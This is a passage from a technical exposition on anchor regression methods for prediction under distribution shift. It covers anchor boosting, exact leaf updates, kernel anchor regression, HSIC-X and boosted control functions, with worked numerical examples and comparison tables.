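| Steps | moderate | linear + forest | 23.5% | 22.7% | 18.3% |
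| Steps | strong | forest | 28.6% | 25.0% | 18.0% |
| Steps | strong | linear + forest | 65.6% | 57.1% | 39.5% |
| Linear and steps | moderate | forest | 12.5% | 11.1% | −3.7% |
| Linear and steps | moderate | linear + forest | 19.5% | 18.9% | 12.6% |
| Linear and steps | strong | forest | −100.8% | −73.9% | −30.1% |
| Linear and steps | strong | linear + forest | 83.3% | 73.4% | 47.6% |

The anchor penalty had its best and worst results on the same data. It cut the median error by 83 per cent with the linear-plus-forest learner but doubled it with the plain forest.

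The 83 per cent reduction is so large partly because the unpenalised linear-plus-forest learner was a very poor baseline here. Bühlmann also found that the penalised version's median error was only 15 per cent lower than that of a plain, unpenalised forest. The two figures imply that the unpenalised linear-plus-forest learner had about five times the median error of the plain forest.

### Why the penalty doubled the forest's error

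A tree splits only at values between training observations, so its prediction stays constant as a predictor moves beyond its outermost split. The same is true of any sum or average of trees. Bühlmann attributes the poor result to the forest's inability to extrapolate when the strong shift moves both X and Y far outside their training ranges.

This flatness explains why a forest does badly, but not why the penalty made it worse, since the unpenalised forest is just as flat. To explain the penalty's effect, we ignore the steps and the small noise terms, so that every predictor equals S = A₁ + A₂ + 2H. The best linear coefficient on S is then (3 − γ)/(2 + γ) in the first design and 2 more than that in the second. Under the strong shift, S averages 20. We assume that a forest follows the fitted line up to S = 5, about two standard deviations above the training mean, and is flat beyond that.

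| | Steps | Linear and steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome under the strong shift | −20 | 20 |
| Straight line, γ = 1 | 13 | 53 |
| Straight line, γ = 7 | −9 | 31 |
| Flat beyond S = 5, γ = 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Flat beyond S = 5, γ = 7 | −2 | 8 |

In both designs the penalty lowers the slope. The straight line was far too high, so its error falls from 33 to 11. A lower slope also lowers the forest's plateau. In the first design the plateau was too high, and the error falls from 23 to 18. In the second the plateau was already too low, because the forest stopped rising at S = 5 while the outcome went on to 20, so the penalty raises the error from 7 to 12.

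These rough figures are close to the simulated ones, including the fivefold gap between the unpenalised line (33) and the unpenalised forest (7). In the second design, the unpenalised forest's slope was too steep and its plateau began too early. These errors partly cancelled, and the penalty corrected only the slope.

Bühlmann also tested a design in which each predictor responds to the two anchors with its own random coefficients. Under a strong shift, the median error fell by 9.6 per cent with a forest. With the linear-plus-forest learner, the median error fell by 28.5 per cent but the largest error fell by only 1.5 per cent. He used the same data to study variable importance, measured as the rise in training error when one predictor's values are shuffled. Only X₂ and X₃ affect the outcome, and anchor boosting with the linear-plus-forest learner ranked both much higher than an ordinary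 forest did.

### Exact leaf values

Londschien and colleagues built a faster version of anchor boosting on LightGBM, a widely used boosted-tree library. Their version starts from the mean outcome and fits each tree to the same pseudo-response as before, but then recomputes the leaf values.

Their loss ℓ is half the anchor objective, summed rather than averaged over the observations. Its gradient with respect to the predictions is −(r + (γ − 1)Πr), and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is I + (γ − 1)Π. Let g be the gradient, H the Hessian (in this formula only) and M the matrix that records which leaf each observation falls into. The leaf values are

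β = −(MᵀHM)⁻¹Mᵀg.

Because the loss is quadratic, this single step gives the leaf values that minimize the loss for that tree. The algorithm then multiplies them by the learning rate and adds them to the predictor.

The matrix to invert has only one row per leaf. With environment labels as anchors, all it needs is a table of counts. If leaf k holds nₖ observations, of which nₑₖ come from environment e, the entry for leaves k and l is

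(nₖ if k = l, otherwise 0) + (γ − 1) Σₑ nₑₖnₑₗ/nₑ.

The second term is what links the leaves. It is zero for two leaves that share no environment.

For example, suppose four observations have outcomes 2, 0, 0 and −2, with the first two from environment 1 and the last two from environment 2. The only predictor has one value for the first three observations and another for the fourth, so the tree has leaves {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Let γ = 5.

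The mean outcome is 0, so the first residuals are the outcomes themselves, with means of 1 and −1 in the two environments. Adding four times these means gives pseudo-responses of 6, 4, −4 and −6, which sum to 6 in the first leaf and −6 in the second. The leaf values a and b therefore solve

13a + 2b = 6,  2a + 3b = −6,

which gives a ≈ 0.86 and b ≈ −2.57. The table compares them with two alternatives, each applied in full. The last column is the sum of squared residuals plus γ − 1 times the sum of squares of Πr, which is twice ℓ.

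| Leaf values | {1, 2, 3} | {4} | Mean residuals | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0 | 0 | 1 and −1 | 24 |
| Average pseudo-response | 2 | −6 | −1 and 1 | 40 |
| Plain least squares | 0.67 | −2 | 0.33 and −0.33 | 4.44 |
| Exact anchor values | 0.86 | −2.57 | 0.14 and −0.14 | 3.43 |

Plain least squares ignores the penalty and leaves mean residuals more than twice as large as the exact values do. Averaging the pseudo-response in each leaf, as a standard boosting program would, overshoots so far that the mean residuals change sign and the objective rises.

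A small learning rate can compensate, but how small it must be depends on γ. In this example the averaged values are (γ + 2)/3 times the exact ones. At γ = 5 the factor is 2.3, so a learning rate of 0.1 is safe. At γ = 100 the factor is 34, so the same learning rate gives a step 3.4 times as long as the exact one, which raises the objective.

Londschien and colleagues first tried averaged leaf values and ran into this problem. The best learning rate varied strongly with γ, they needed more trees, and tuning made the results less stable. When γ was 50 or more, the algorithm diverged even at learning rates of 0.001 and below. For squared error, averaged leaf values cannot raise the loss as long as the learning rate times γ is below 2, so this divergence probably arose in classification. With the second-order update, the learning rate no longer needed tuning.

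### Two classes

For an outcome with two classes, coded y = 1 and y = −1, Londschien and colleagues use the probit model. It turns a score f into a probability Φ(f), where Φ is the normal distribution function and φ its density. The loss is the distributional anchor loss, with r now the score residual:

ℓ = −Σᵢ log Φ(yᵢfᵢ) + ½(γ − 1)‖Πr‖²,  rᵢ = yᵢφ(fᵢ)/Φ(yᵢfᵢ).

A patient with a score of 2 has a predicted probability of 97.7 per cent. The score residual is 0.06 if the event occurs and −2.37 if it does not, so confident but wrong predictions dominate a hospital's mean residual.

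The pseudo-response changes too. In regression, every patient in a hospital receives the same addition, (γ − 1) times the mean residual. Here the algorithm multiplies that addition by the rate at which the patient's residual changes with the score. For the patient with a score of 2, this rate is 0.11 if the event occurs and 0.89 if it does not. The penalty therefore acts mainly through patients whose residuals respond strongly to the score.

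This loss is not quadratic, so one step of Newton's method updates the leaf values by minimising a quadratic approximation. Such steps are reliable when the loss is convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction. Londschien and colleagues say they chose the probit model for this reason. They describe its anchor loss as convex, while the logistic version is visibly not convex at γ = 4.

Their comparison plots the loss for a single observation, and there the probit loss is indeed convex. With two observations it can fail to be. Suppose a hospital has two patients, both with a score of 2, and only the first has the event. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the first patient's score is about

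0.114 − 0.207(γ − 1),

which is negative once γ exceeds 1.55. The squared score residual of one patient is convex, but the penalty squares a mean in which positive and negative residuals offset each other.

Where the curvature is negative, a Newton step can move in the wrong direction. The risk is smaller when leaves mix many patients. For example, if the two patients share a leaf, the curvature for that leaf is positive at every γ of 1 or more. Londschien and colleagues report that the second-order update removed the instability they had seen, so the problem may be rare in practice. Convexity does not rule it out, however, so a user who sets a large γ for a classifier should check that the training loss keeps falling.

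### Forests that choose their splits on the anchor loss

Both boosting algorithms compute the pseudo-response from the anchor loss, but select each tree's splits by ordinary least squares on it. A tree-fitting algorithm can instead select the splits that lower the anchor loss the most.

Ulmer, Scheidegger and Bühlmann (2025) developed the algorithm in *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* for a different problem, hidden confounders that affect many predictors at once. They minimise ‖Q(Y − f(X))‖²/n, where the matrix Q shrinks the directions in which the predictors vary most. Replacing Q with W gives the anchor objective. The R package described in *Spectrally Deconfounded Models* (Ulmer and Scheidegger, 2025) accepts an anchor and a value of γ for this purpose.

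In an ordinary tree, splitting one leaf doesn't affect the others, so the program can score the split using only that leaf's observations. Multiplying by Q or W mixes observations from different leaves, so after every split Ulmer and colleagues re-estimate all the leaf values jointly with a linear regression of the transformed outcomes on the transformed leaf indicators. With W, this gives the same leaf values as the exact update in anchor boosting.

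Scoring the candidate splits takes most of the computation, since each one in principle requires a new regression. Ulmer and colleagues avoid these regressions by removing from the transformed indicator of a candidate leaf everything that the existing leaves explain. The reduction in loss is the squared projection of the transformed outcome on what remains. To save more time, they score only the candidate splits in the two newest leaves after each split and reuse the old scores elsewhere. The reused scores are slightly out of date, because a split in one leaf changes the value of splits in all the others, but Ulmer and colleagues argue that the change is small. For a single tree, the package can optionally recompute every score.

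Even with these savings, the running time grows faster than the sample size, and Londschien and colleagues rejected the method as prohibitive for their millions of observations. The package's function for W also returns a full n × n matrix, which would take about 8 terabytes of memory for a million observations. With a few environment labels, W only rescales environment averages, so an implementation that uses less memory should be possible.

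| | Bühlmann's boosting with forests | LightGBM version | Anchor forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits chosen to fit | the pseudo-response | the pseudo-response | the anchor loss |
| Leaf values | average pseudo-response | exact for squared error, one Newton step for two classes | exact |
| Outcomes | continuous | continuous or two classes | continuous |

It is not yet known whether better splits are worth the extra computation. Ulmer and colleagues tested Q by measuring how well a forest recovers the causal function under dense confounding. Their experiments did not measure prediction under anchor shifts.

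Two defaults in the package can mislead users. The forest function sets γ to 7, but the single-tree function sets it to 0.5, and a value below 1 moves the fit towards partialling out the anchor. Both functions also apply the confounding correction Q by default, so a user who wants only the anchor penalty has to select the option "no_deconfounding".

### Settings and running time

The LightGBM version takes 30 to 60 seconds on a 32-core machine to fit 1,000 trees to a million observations with 100 predictors and six environments. Its documentation, *Anchor Boosting*, gives defaults of 100 trees and a learning rate of 0.1. Londschien and colleagues raised the number of trees to 1,000 for their intensive-care models.

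They also limited the trees to a depth of 3, or at most eight leaves. LightGBM always splits the leaf with the largest gain next, and without a limit its trees vary a lot from sample to sample. They set the minimum gain for a split to 0.1 so that LightGBM wouldn't split leaves in which nothing varies. Categorical anchors need one 0/1 column per category. The documentation recommends using as many threads as there are physical cores.

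The software has no counterpart to Bühlmann's stopping rules, so the user chooses the number of trees. Londschien and colleagues tried 500, 1,000 and 2,000 trees at depths of 2, 3 and 4. At a given depth, performance varied with γ in much the same way for all three numbers of trees. They infer that the penalty acts mainly in the early rounds, which is consistent with the penalty fading as the training residuals shrink.

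### Which guarantees are missing

Londschien and colleagues state that anchor regression's robustness guarantees hold for linear models, or for models that are linear in suitable learned features, but are unavailable for anchor boosting. The only exception they mention is a "very preliminary result on risk constancy" at γ = ∞. They cite Bühlmann's proposition for it, but that proposition covers only the mean residual.

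Boosting also does not meet the proposition's conditions. It uses a finite γ, shallow trees and early stopping, so the mean training residuals are small at best. The link between γ and the size of the shifts it covers is also unproved for trees. Londschien and colleagues expect it to resemble the linear case, but they treat γ as a tuning parameter.

### Flat extrapolation as a safeguard and as an error

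They give no guarantee but point to how trees extrapolate. When the predictors move far from the training data, a linear model can produce extreme predictions, which are justified only if the linear relation continues to hold. A tree ensemble predicts a constant there, which they regard as a conservative way to handle a shift.

They add that this keeps predictions within the range of observed outcomes. That is true of an ordinary forest, which averages outcomes, but the anchor penalty can push predictions outside that range. In the worked example, the lowest outcome is −2 and the exact leaf value is −2.57. Predictions are still bounded because a tree ensemble has finitely many leaves, and moving a predictor beyond its training range has no more effect than moving it to the edge of that range.

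The earlier counterexample, in which X = A + H and Y = H² − 1 + ε, shows how much a flat fit outside the training range can help. The quadratic anchor fit, (X² − 2)/3, had an error of 12 at A = 3 and 76 at A = 5, excluding the noise variance τ². Suppose a tree ensemble learns the same curve for X between −3 and 3 and is flat outside that range. Its error is about 6.5 at A = 3 and 7.6 at A = 5, and it settles at 7.4 for very large shifts instead of growing without limit. Predicting zero would still be much better, with an error of 2.

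This works because X has no effect on Y in that example, so Y stays where it was when X shifts. In Bühlmann's second design, Y shifts with the predictors while the forest's predictions stay flat, so the forest's squared error grows without limit as the shift grows. Adding a linear component fixes this, but it assumes that the linear trend continues. The unpenalised linear-plus-forest learner extrapolated with a confounded slope and did five times worse than the forest.

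The impossibility theorem of Christiansen and colleagues shows that the training data cannot determine which behaviour is right, so the choice must rest on subject knowledge. A flat prediction is sensible if a drug's effect levels off at high doses, but a linear component is probably better when the outcome is a later measurement of one of the predictors, such as tomorrow's creatinine predicted from today's.

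A user can at least check how much this choice matters by counting the patients at the new hospital whose predictors lie beyond the outermost splits, which requires no outcome data. If there are few, the form of extrapolation hardly matters. But a low count does not show that the model is safe, because a change in the hidden confounder can alter the relation between X and Y while leaving every predictor within its usual range.

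If some outcomes from the new hospital are available, the LightGBM version can also re-estimate the leaf values. It keeps every split, passes the new patients through each tree in turn, and replaces each leaf value with a weighted average of the old value and one fitted to the new patients without the penalty. Leaves that no new patient reaches keep their old values. By default the old value gets no weight, which is risky with only a few new patients. Londschien and colleagues choose the weight by cross-validation on the new data. Refitting can correct the height of a plateau in the predictions, but not its flat shape, because the splits still come from the original hospitals' data.

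## Kernel estimators and penalties that see nonlinear dependence on the anchor

The tree methods keep the original penalty, which applies to the part of the residual that a linear regression on the anchor predicts. When the anchors are hospital labels, this regression predicts each hospital's mean residual exactly. When the anchor is continuous, it may miss much of how the mean residual varies with the anchor. Suppose the anchor is the day of the year, and a model predicts too few deaths in January and December and too many in June. Its residuals have no linear trend over the year, so the penalty is close to zero and raising γ changes almost nothing.

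### An error that a linear penalty misses

The normal version of the earlier counterexample shows how much this can cost. Let A and H be independent standard normal variables, and let

X = A + H,  Y = H² − 1 + ε,

where ε is independent noise with variance τ². As shown earlier, the linear penalty has no effect here, and the fit stays at (X² − 2)/4 for every γ of at least 1.

Now replace the linear projection with the whole conditional mean, so that the penalty is E[(E[r | A])²]. For the rule f(X) = c(X² − 2), whose mean residual at A = a is −c(a² − 1), it equals 2c², because A² has variance 2. The squared error of the rule is 2 − 4c + 8c² + τ², so the objective becomes

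2 − 4c + 8c² + 2(γ − 1)c² + τ²,

which is smallest at c = 1/(3 + γ). No other function of X achieves a lower value. (For normal variables, the mean of a Hermite polynomial in X given A is a multiple of the Hermite polynomial of the same degree in A, so terms of other degrees only add to the objective.)

If A's standard deviation at test time is three times its training value, the mean squared shift is 9, so the shift lies in the linear theorem's robustness set for γ = 9. The table omits τ² throughout.

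| Rule | c | Training error | Its own objective at γ = 9 | Error with A scaled by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty | 1/4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 17.5 |
| Penalty on the whole mean | 1/12 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 3.5 |
| Predicting zero | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The better penalty removes most of the damage, but its objective of 1.83 is only about half the actual error, and a constant prediction would have had a lower error than either fit. The error can also exceed 3.5 within the set. For any nonzero c, rare but very large shifts with the same mean square can raise it without limit.

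The equality fails because the mean residual grows with the square of the anchor, and the error therefore grows with the fourth power. If A is scaled by s, the error of the rule is

2 − 4c + (3s⁴ + 2s² + 3)c² + τ².

The objective has the same form, with 6 + 2γ in place of the bracket. The two agree for every c if γ = (3s⁴ + 2s² − 3)/2, which is 26.5 for s = 2 and 129 for s = 3. For a linear rule, the values are 4 and 9. γ can therefore still be matched to a shift, but the conversion depends on the shape of the predictor and of the system, so an analyst would have to know both.

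### Penalising every function of the anchor

The penalty on the whole mean can also be written as a search for the function of the anchor that best predicts the residual:

E[(E[r | A])²] = max over g of { 2E[r g(A)] − E[g(A)²] }.

This holds because E[r g(A)] = E[m(A) g(A)], where m(A) = E[r | A], and 2mg − g² is at most m², with equality at g = m. The maximum is the ordinary anchor penalty if g must be linear, but in the example above it already reaches the full 2c² if g can be any quadratic. An analyst can also use splines, trees or a second neural network for g, and the penalty then covers the part of m(A) that the chosen class can represent.

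A richer class isn't always better. Suppose g is a combination of k fixed functions of the anchor, fitted to n observations whose residuals have variance σ² around their means. The fit absorbs noise with an average square of σ²k/n, which the penalty multiplies by γ − 1. Relative to the noise, the mean residual then has an effective weight of

γ / (1 + (γ − 1)k/n),

which cannot exceed n/k. For environment labels, this is Londschien's limit of one unit of γ per observation in each environment. With 1,000 observations and 50 functions, a nominal γ of 20 acts like one of about 10. If g can fit every residual exactly, then k = n and the effective weight is 1, so the estimator is back at least squares. A flexible penalty therefore needs regularisation of its own.

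### Kernel anchor regression

Kernels provide both the flexible function of the anchor and the regularisation. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of their feature vectors, ψ(x) and ψ(x′). For example, the kernel (1 + xx′)² corresponds to the features 1, √2x and x². The Gaussian kernel, which decays with the squared distance between x and x′, corresponds to infinitely many features, whose combinations can approximate practically any function. A method that is linear in the features and uses only their inner products can use kernel values instead of computing the features.

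Shi and Xu (2022), in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery via Kernel Anchor Regression*, use one kernel for the predictors and another for the anchor. Their objective is the familiar

E[(r − Πr)²] + γ E[(Πr)²],  r = Y − f(X),

except that f is linear in the features ψ(X), and Π projects onto the features φ(A) of the anchor. With a Gaussian kernel for the anchor, Π approximates the whole conditional mean, so in the normal example the method aims for c = 1/(3 + γ).

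The computation has a projection stage and a regression stage.

1. *Projection.* Take n observations and fit two kernel ridge regressions on the anchor, one for Y and one for the features of X. Ridge regression adds a penalty α on the size of the coefficients. Both fits predict by weighted averages of the training values. At the anchor value a, the weights are w(a) = (K_A + nαI)⁻¹k_A(a), where K_A holds the kernel values between the n training anchors and k_A(a) those between each of them and a.

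2. *Transformation.* Take m further observations and stretch the part that the anchor predicts, exactly as in the linear method:

 ỹₗ = yₗ + (√γ − 1) Σⱼ wⱼ(aₗ) yⱼ,

 ψ̃ₗ = ψ(xₗ) + (√γ − 1) Σⱼ wⱼ(aₗ) ψ(xⱼ).

3. *Regression.* Fit a kernel ridge regression of ỹ on ψ̃ with a ridge penalty ξ. If K̃ is the matrix of inner products between the vectors ψ̃ₗ, the solution is

 f(x) = Σₗ βₗ ⟨ψ̃ₗ, ψ(x)⟩,  β = (K̃ + mξI)⁻¹ỹ.

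Every inner product here is a sum of kernel values, so the solution has a closed form. Computing it requires inverting an n × n and an m × m matrix, which becomes impractical beyond some tens of thousands of observations without approximations.

The steps above describe the two-stage variant, which uses the same n observations for both projections. In the three-stage variant, Shi and Xu estimate the projection of X from one sample and that of Y from another, each with its own ridge penalty, and use a third sample for the regression. They prefer this variant because the best penalty for one projection may be wrong for the other. They don't discuss a drawback of using separate samples. If the predictor tracks the outcome, chance errors in the two averages partly cancel in the residual when both projections come from the same patients, but add up when they come from different patients.

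### What the theory of the kernel method covers

The main theorem of Shi and Xu concerns the three-stage estimator. It gives the rate at which its value of the anchor objective approaches the lowest achievable one. Under their conditions the gap shrinks at best like

m^(−bc/(bc + 1)),

where b > 1 measures how quickly the eigenvalues of the transformed features decay, and c, between 1 and 2, measures the smoothness of the target. If both are 2, the gap shrinks like m^(−4/5).

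The conditions include bounded kernels, smooth true projections that lie in the chosen kernel classes, and a bounded outcome, which rules out the normal example. The theorem also requires far more data for the projections than for the regression. To reach the best rate, the sample for projecting X must grow faster than m³, where m is the regression sample size. In the main simulation, m is 200, so m³ is 8 million, but the projection sample has 250 observations. Rates leave out constants, so 8 million is not a recommended sample size, but the theorem gives little assurance about samples this small.

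All of this concerns the objective on the training distribution. Shi and Xu prove no bound on the error under a shift.

It is tempting to borrow one from the linear theorem, because they do analyse a structural model that is linear in the features:

ψ(X) = B₁φ(A) + B₂H + noise,  Y = B₃φ(A) + B₄H + B₅ψ(X) + noise,

where the noise is independent of A and H. In such a system the linear proof goes through for additive shifts of the feature vector. The trouble is that such shifts rarely correspond to any change in X. Under a Gaussian kernel every feature vector has length 1, since k(x, x) = 1, and adding a fixed vector generally produces something that is not the feature vector of any patient. The model itself is also hard to satisfy. If X = A + H, the feature X² contains 2AH, a product that is neither a function of A plus a function of H nor independent noise. Learned features avoid this problem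 only if the shifts really are additive in them.

The same model underlies their identifiability theorem, which lists cases where the estimator's target equals the causal effect B₅:

- the hidden confounder does not affect Y, and γ = 0;
- the anchor's effects on Y other than through X cancel or are absent, and γ = ∞;
- both of these conditions on the system hold, with any γ;
- the bias due to the anchor is −a times the bias due to the confounder, for some a > 0, and γ = 1/a.

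In the last case, γ makes two biases cancel and is unrelated to the size of a shift. An analyst can't determine a from observational data, so they can't choose this γ deliberately.

A Gaussian kernel also makes the prediction approach zero far from the training data, because all kernel values do. A tree ensemble instead keeps predicting the value it reached at the edge of the data. In the normal example, returning to zero happens to be right because X has no effect on Y. For an outcome that keeps rising with X, it would be worse than staying constant. Centring Y first at least makes the prediction return to the average outcome.

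### Experiments with the kernel method

Shi and Xu mostly measure how well the methods recover a causal curve. In the main simulation the curve is

sgn(X − 0.5) ln(|16X − 8| + 1),

with X between 0 and 1. The outcome also contains 0.75 times a hidden confounder and −0.25 times the anchor, and the anchor is correlated with the confounder. They used 700 observations, γ = 2 and Gaussian kernels, and repeated the simulation 50 times. Both kernel variants had a lower mean squared error than kernel instrumental-variable regression, kernel ridge regression, kernel partialling out and four linear methods. The three-stage variant did slightly better than the two-stage one.

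The identifiability theorem does not explain this success, because the confounder affects Y, the anchor's other paths to Y do not cancel, and the two biases point in the same direction. The variants differ in regularisation as well as in how they split the data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. The ridge penalty is 1.5 divided by the square root of the sample size, which is 0.095 for the three-stage projections and 0.067 for the two-stage ones.

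A second simulation, with 1,000 observations and a valid instrument, varied γ from 0 to 100. At γ = 2 both variants beat kernel instrumental-variable regression, even though that method, which corresponds to γ = ∞, targets the true curve. This result is plausible because a moderate γ reduces variance while allowing some confounding bias. But Shi and Xu chose a constant in each estimator's ridge penalties by minimising the error against the true curve, which is unknown in real data.

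Two experiments come closer to prediction under a shift. In one, each method was trained on observations with a negative anchor and tested on the rest, then the halves were swapped. Kernel anchor regression had the lowest prediction error and the most similar errors in the two directions. These tests move the anchor entirely outside its training range, where none of the paper's theorems apply.

The other used 1,000 people from a US survey of medical spending, with the logarithm of smoking amount as X, the logarithm of medical spending as Y and the age at which a person last smoked as the anchor. With γ = 2.9, models trained on men predicted spending for women better than the other kernel methods and linear anchor regression did. Sex was not the anchor, so the penalty was not set up to cover this test shift. The anchor is also doubtful because people often quit smoking due to illness, and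 health, a cause of spending, then influences the anchor too.

### NILE: a constant mean and straight-line extrapolation

As γ grows, the penalty on the whole mean pushes E[Y − f(X) | A] towards zero if some function f can make it zero. In the normal example, c = 1/(3 + γ) tends to zero, which is the causal answer. Estimators built on the condition E[Y − f(X) | A] = 0 require the anchor to be an instrument, and a hospital label rarely is one.

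Christiansen and colleagues designed NILE (Non-linear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator) for this setting. It assumes that the causal function f₀ continues as a straight line beyond the training range of X. Under this assumption, they prove that NILE converges to the function with the lowest worst-case error, which here is f₀ itself.

If the assumption is wrong, the error can be large, even when the fit is perfect on the training range. Suppose the true curve is x² and the training data end at x = 3. The straight continuation has slope 6, so it gives 21 at x = 5, where the true value is 25, and 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

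Christiansen and colleagues require X to cause Y, but only in a structural model that reproduces the training and test distributions. The model can be wrong about everything else. For example, suppose X₁ affects Y, and Y affects a laboratory value X₂ = k(Y) + noise. If the shifts act additively on X₂ alone, an analyst can relabel the noise in Y as a hidden confounder of X₂ and Y. The rewritten model has the required form, with a causal function that uses only X₁. The framework still doesn't cover direct interventions on Y.

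### Requiring the whole residual to be independent of the anchor

The residual's spread can change with the anchor even when its mean does not. Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, require the residual to be fully independent of the anchor. They point out that when the causal diagram separates the anchor from the noise in Y, the usual argument for zero correlation also establishes independence, so analysts may as well use the stronger condition.

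One of their simulation designs shows the gain:

X = Aε_X + αA + H,  Y = −2X − 4H + ε_Y.

At α = 0 the anchor changes only the variance of X. Write d = −2 − b for the error in the coefficient of a rule bX. With standard normal noise, the residual has mean zero at every anchor value, whatever b is, and variance

d²A² + (d − 4)² + 1.

This is constant only at the causal coefficient b = −2, where d = 0. If A is standard normal, least squares gives b = −4, with a residual variance of 5 at A = 0 and 21 at A = 2. Any penalty on the mean residual, however flexible, leaves the fit at −4.

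HSIC-X minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence, between the residuals and the anchors. Up to scaling, the HSIC estimate is tr(KJLJ), where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of residuals, L holds those between all pairs of anchors, and J is the matrix that subtracts averages. The estimate is large when observations with similar anchors also tend to have similar residuals.

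The choice of kernels determines what the criterion measures. With linear kernels for both the residual and the anchor, it is their squared covariance, which is close to the original penalty. With a linear kernel for the residual and a Gaussian kernel for the anchor, its population value is zero exactly when the mean residual does not vary with the anchor. With Gaussian kernels for both, the population value is zero exactly when the residual and the anchor are independent.

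For prediction, Saengkyongam and colleagues add λ times an ordinary loss to the HSIC term and call the result HSIC-X-pen. They choose the largest λ at which a test does not reject independence, which selects the most predictive function that passes the test. With few observations the test rarely rejects, so the method stays close to least squares and gives the least protection against distribution shifts. λ cannot play the role of γ, because the HSIC term does not measure the size of the errors. The algorithm resets the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth to match the residuals, so doubling every residual leaves the term unchanged.

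The objective is not convex, unlike the one in kernel anchor regression. The algorithm runs gradient descent from the least squares solution and restarts from random values if the test rejects the result. It works with any model that gradient descent can train.

### The guarantee that independence provides

Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that if the residual of f is independent of A in training, then for any convex loss, the expected loss of f is the same under every intervention on A that stays within the training support. This holds because independence means the residual has the same distribution at each anchor value, and the intervention only changes how often each value occurs. The anchor penalty's bound for new mixtures of known environments requires the residual variance to be the same in every environment, a weaker condition that independence implies.

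A second theorem shows that the best predictor with an independent residual has the lowest worst-case error of all functions. It assumes that at least one possible shift removes the confounding between Y and the predictors that the anchor affects, given the other predictors, while X keeps its training support. The result can hold even when the data do not determine f₀.

Neither theorem covers new anchor values, and the binary counterexample shows that this is a real limitation. There A is −1 or 1, and the residual of c(X² − 2) is

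(1 − c)(H² − 1) − 2cAH + ε.

Since H is symmetric around zero, AH and H² have the same joint distribution at both anchor values, so the residual is independent of A for every c. HSIC-X-pen therefore returns the least-squares fit unchanged, with the same large error at A = 3 as before, which shows that independence within the training environments doesn't guarantee a small error outside them.

Independence can also be impossible to achieve. If one hospital records its outcomes less accurately than the others, no function makes the residual independent of the hospital label. A strong penalty may then favour a function that adds error in the hospitals with more accurate records, the same distortion that noisy environments cause in V-REx.

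### Experiments with HSIC-X

Saengkyongam and colleagues ran the design above with 1,000 observations, normal and binary anchors, and the linear effect as well as a curved one with twelve coefficients. HSIC-X estimated the causal function more accurately than two-stage least squares in almost all settings. The gap was widest for the curved effect with a binary anchor, where two environment means cannot determine twelve coefficients. HSIC-X with a neural network in place of known basis functions also did better than DeepGMM and DeepIV, two neural-network methods for instrumental variables that rely on the mean of the residual.

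The prediction experiment had two hidden confounders, H₁ and H₂:

X₁ = H₁·1{A ≤ 3.5} + 0.1A + 2Aε₁,  X₂ = H₂ + ε₂,  Y = f₀(X₁, X₂) + H₁ + H₂.

The anchor lies between 0 and 4 and barely affects the mean of X₁, but it strongly affects the spread of X₁. In training, the anchor was mostly below 0.5. The tests shifted it upwards until nearly all its values were above 3.99, where H₁ no longer affects X₁. Least squares and anchor regression deteriorated far more than HSIC-X-pen. The true causal function was the most stable but did worse under small shifts, because it does not use the information about H₂ in X₂.

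The strongest test also shows that a support condition can hold where there is almost no training data. The training distribution extends beyond 3.99, so the theorem applies, but only about one of the 3,000 training observations would be expected at or above that value. The good result depended on what the model learned at lower anchor values.

In an application to 3,010 young men in the United States, the anchor was whether a man grew up near a four-year college, and the target was the effect of a year of education on log wages.

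| Method | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.072 | 0.065 to 0.079 |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.142 | 0.050 to 0.273 |
| HSIC-X | 0.160 | 0.097 to 0.208 |

The HSIC-X interval is half as wide as the two-stage least squares interval and excludes the least-squares estimate. The extra precision depends on the stronger assumption that the residual is independent of college proximity. If education raises some men's wages more than others', the spread of the residual can vary with college proximity even at the correct average effect, which would violate independence. The analysis also estimates a causal effect and does not test prediction in a new population.

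### Boosted control functions

In the binary counterexample, subtracting A from X recovered the hidden confounder and ruled out a quadratic effect of X on Y. More generally, an analyst can compute V = X − E[X | A] and regress Y on X and V together. Suppose Y = f₀(X) + U, and A is independent of U and V jointly. Then

E[Y | X, V] = f₀(X) + E[U | V].

Econometricians call the second term a control function because it absorbs the confounding. With only two anchor values, the regression cannot rule out some effects of X. In the counterexample, each value of V occurs with two values of X that are 2 apart, so an effect with period 2, such as sin(πX), remains possible. Ruling it out requires more anchor values or a limit on how rapidly the function can oscillate.

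At a new hospital V is unknown, because the analyst doesn't know the average that the hospital's conditions produce, so the prediction has to use X alone. Using only f₀ is safe, but it ignores information about U that some predictors may carry however the anchor shifts. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted Control Functions*, keep that information. Their target, the boosted control function, is f₀ plus the average of E[U | V] given the combinations of predictors that the anchor does not move.

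A small system shows the effect. Let H₁, H₂, ε₂ and A be independent standard normal variables, with

X₁ = A + H₁,  X₂ = H₂ + ε₂,  Y = f₀(X₁, X₂) + H₁ + H₂,

where f₀ can be any curve. The anchor never moves X₂, so the boosted control function is f₀ + X₂/2. The data cannot separate the effect of X₂ on Y from its value as a clue to H₂, which means that they do not determine f₀. They do determine the sum, and prediction needs nothing else.

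Gnecco and colleagues prove that the boosted control function is identifiable and optimal in the worst case under the shifts in their model. They use a stronger notion of invariance than earlier work did, because the weaker notions do not ensure generalisation when f₀ is nonlinear and not identifiable, as the binary counterexample shows. Their algorithm, ControlTwicing, estimates the function with nonparametric machine-learning methods. They compare it with robust methods and ordinary error minimisation on synthetic and real data.

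Worst-case optimality again refers to shifts of any strength. The table gives population errors in the small system as the variance of A changes from its training value of 1.

| Predictor | Variance 1 | Variance 9 | Variance 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, f₀ + X₁/2 + X₂/2 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| Penalty on the whole mean, γ = 9, f₀ + X₁/10 + X₂/2 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.56 |
| Boosted control function, f₀ + X₂/2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
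| Causal function, f₀ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

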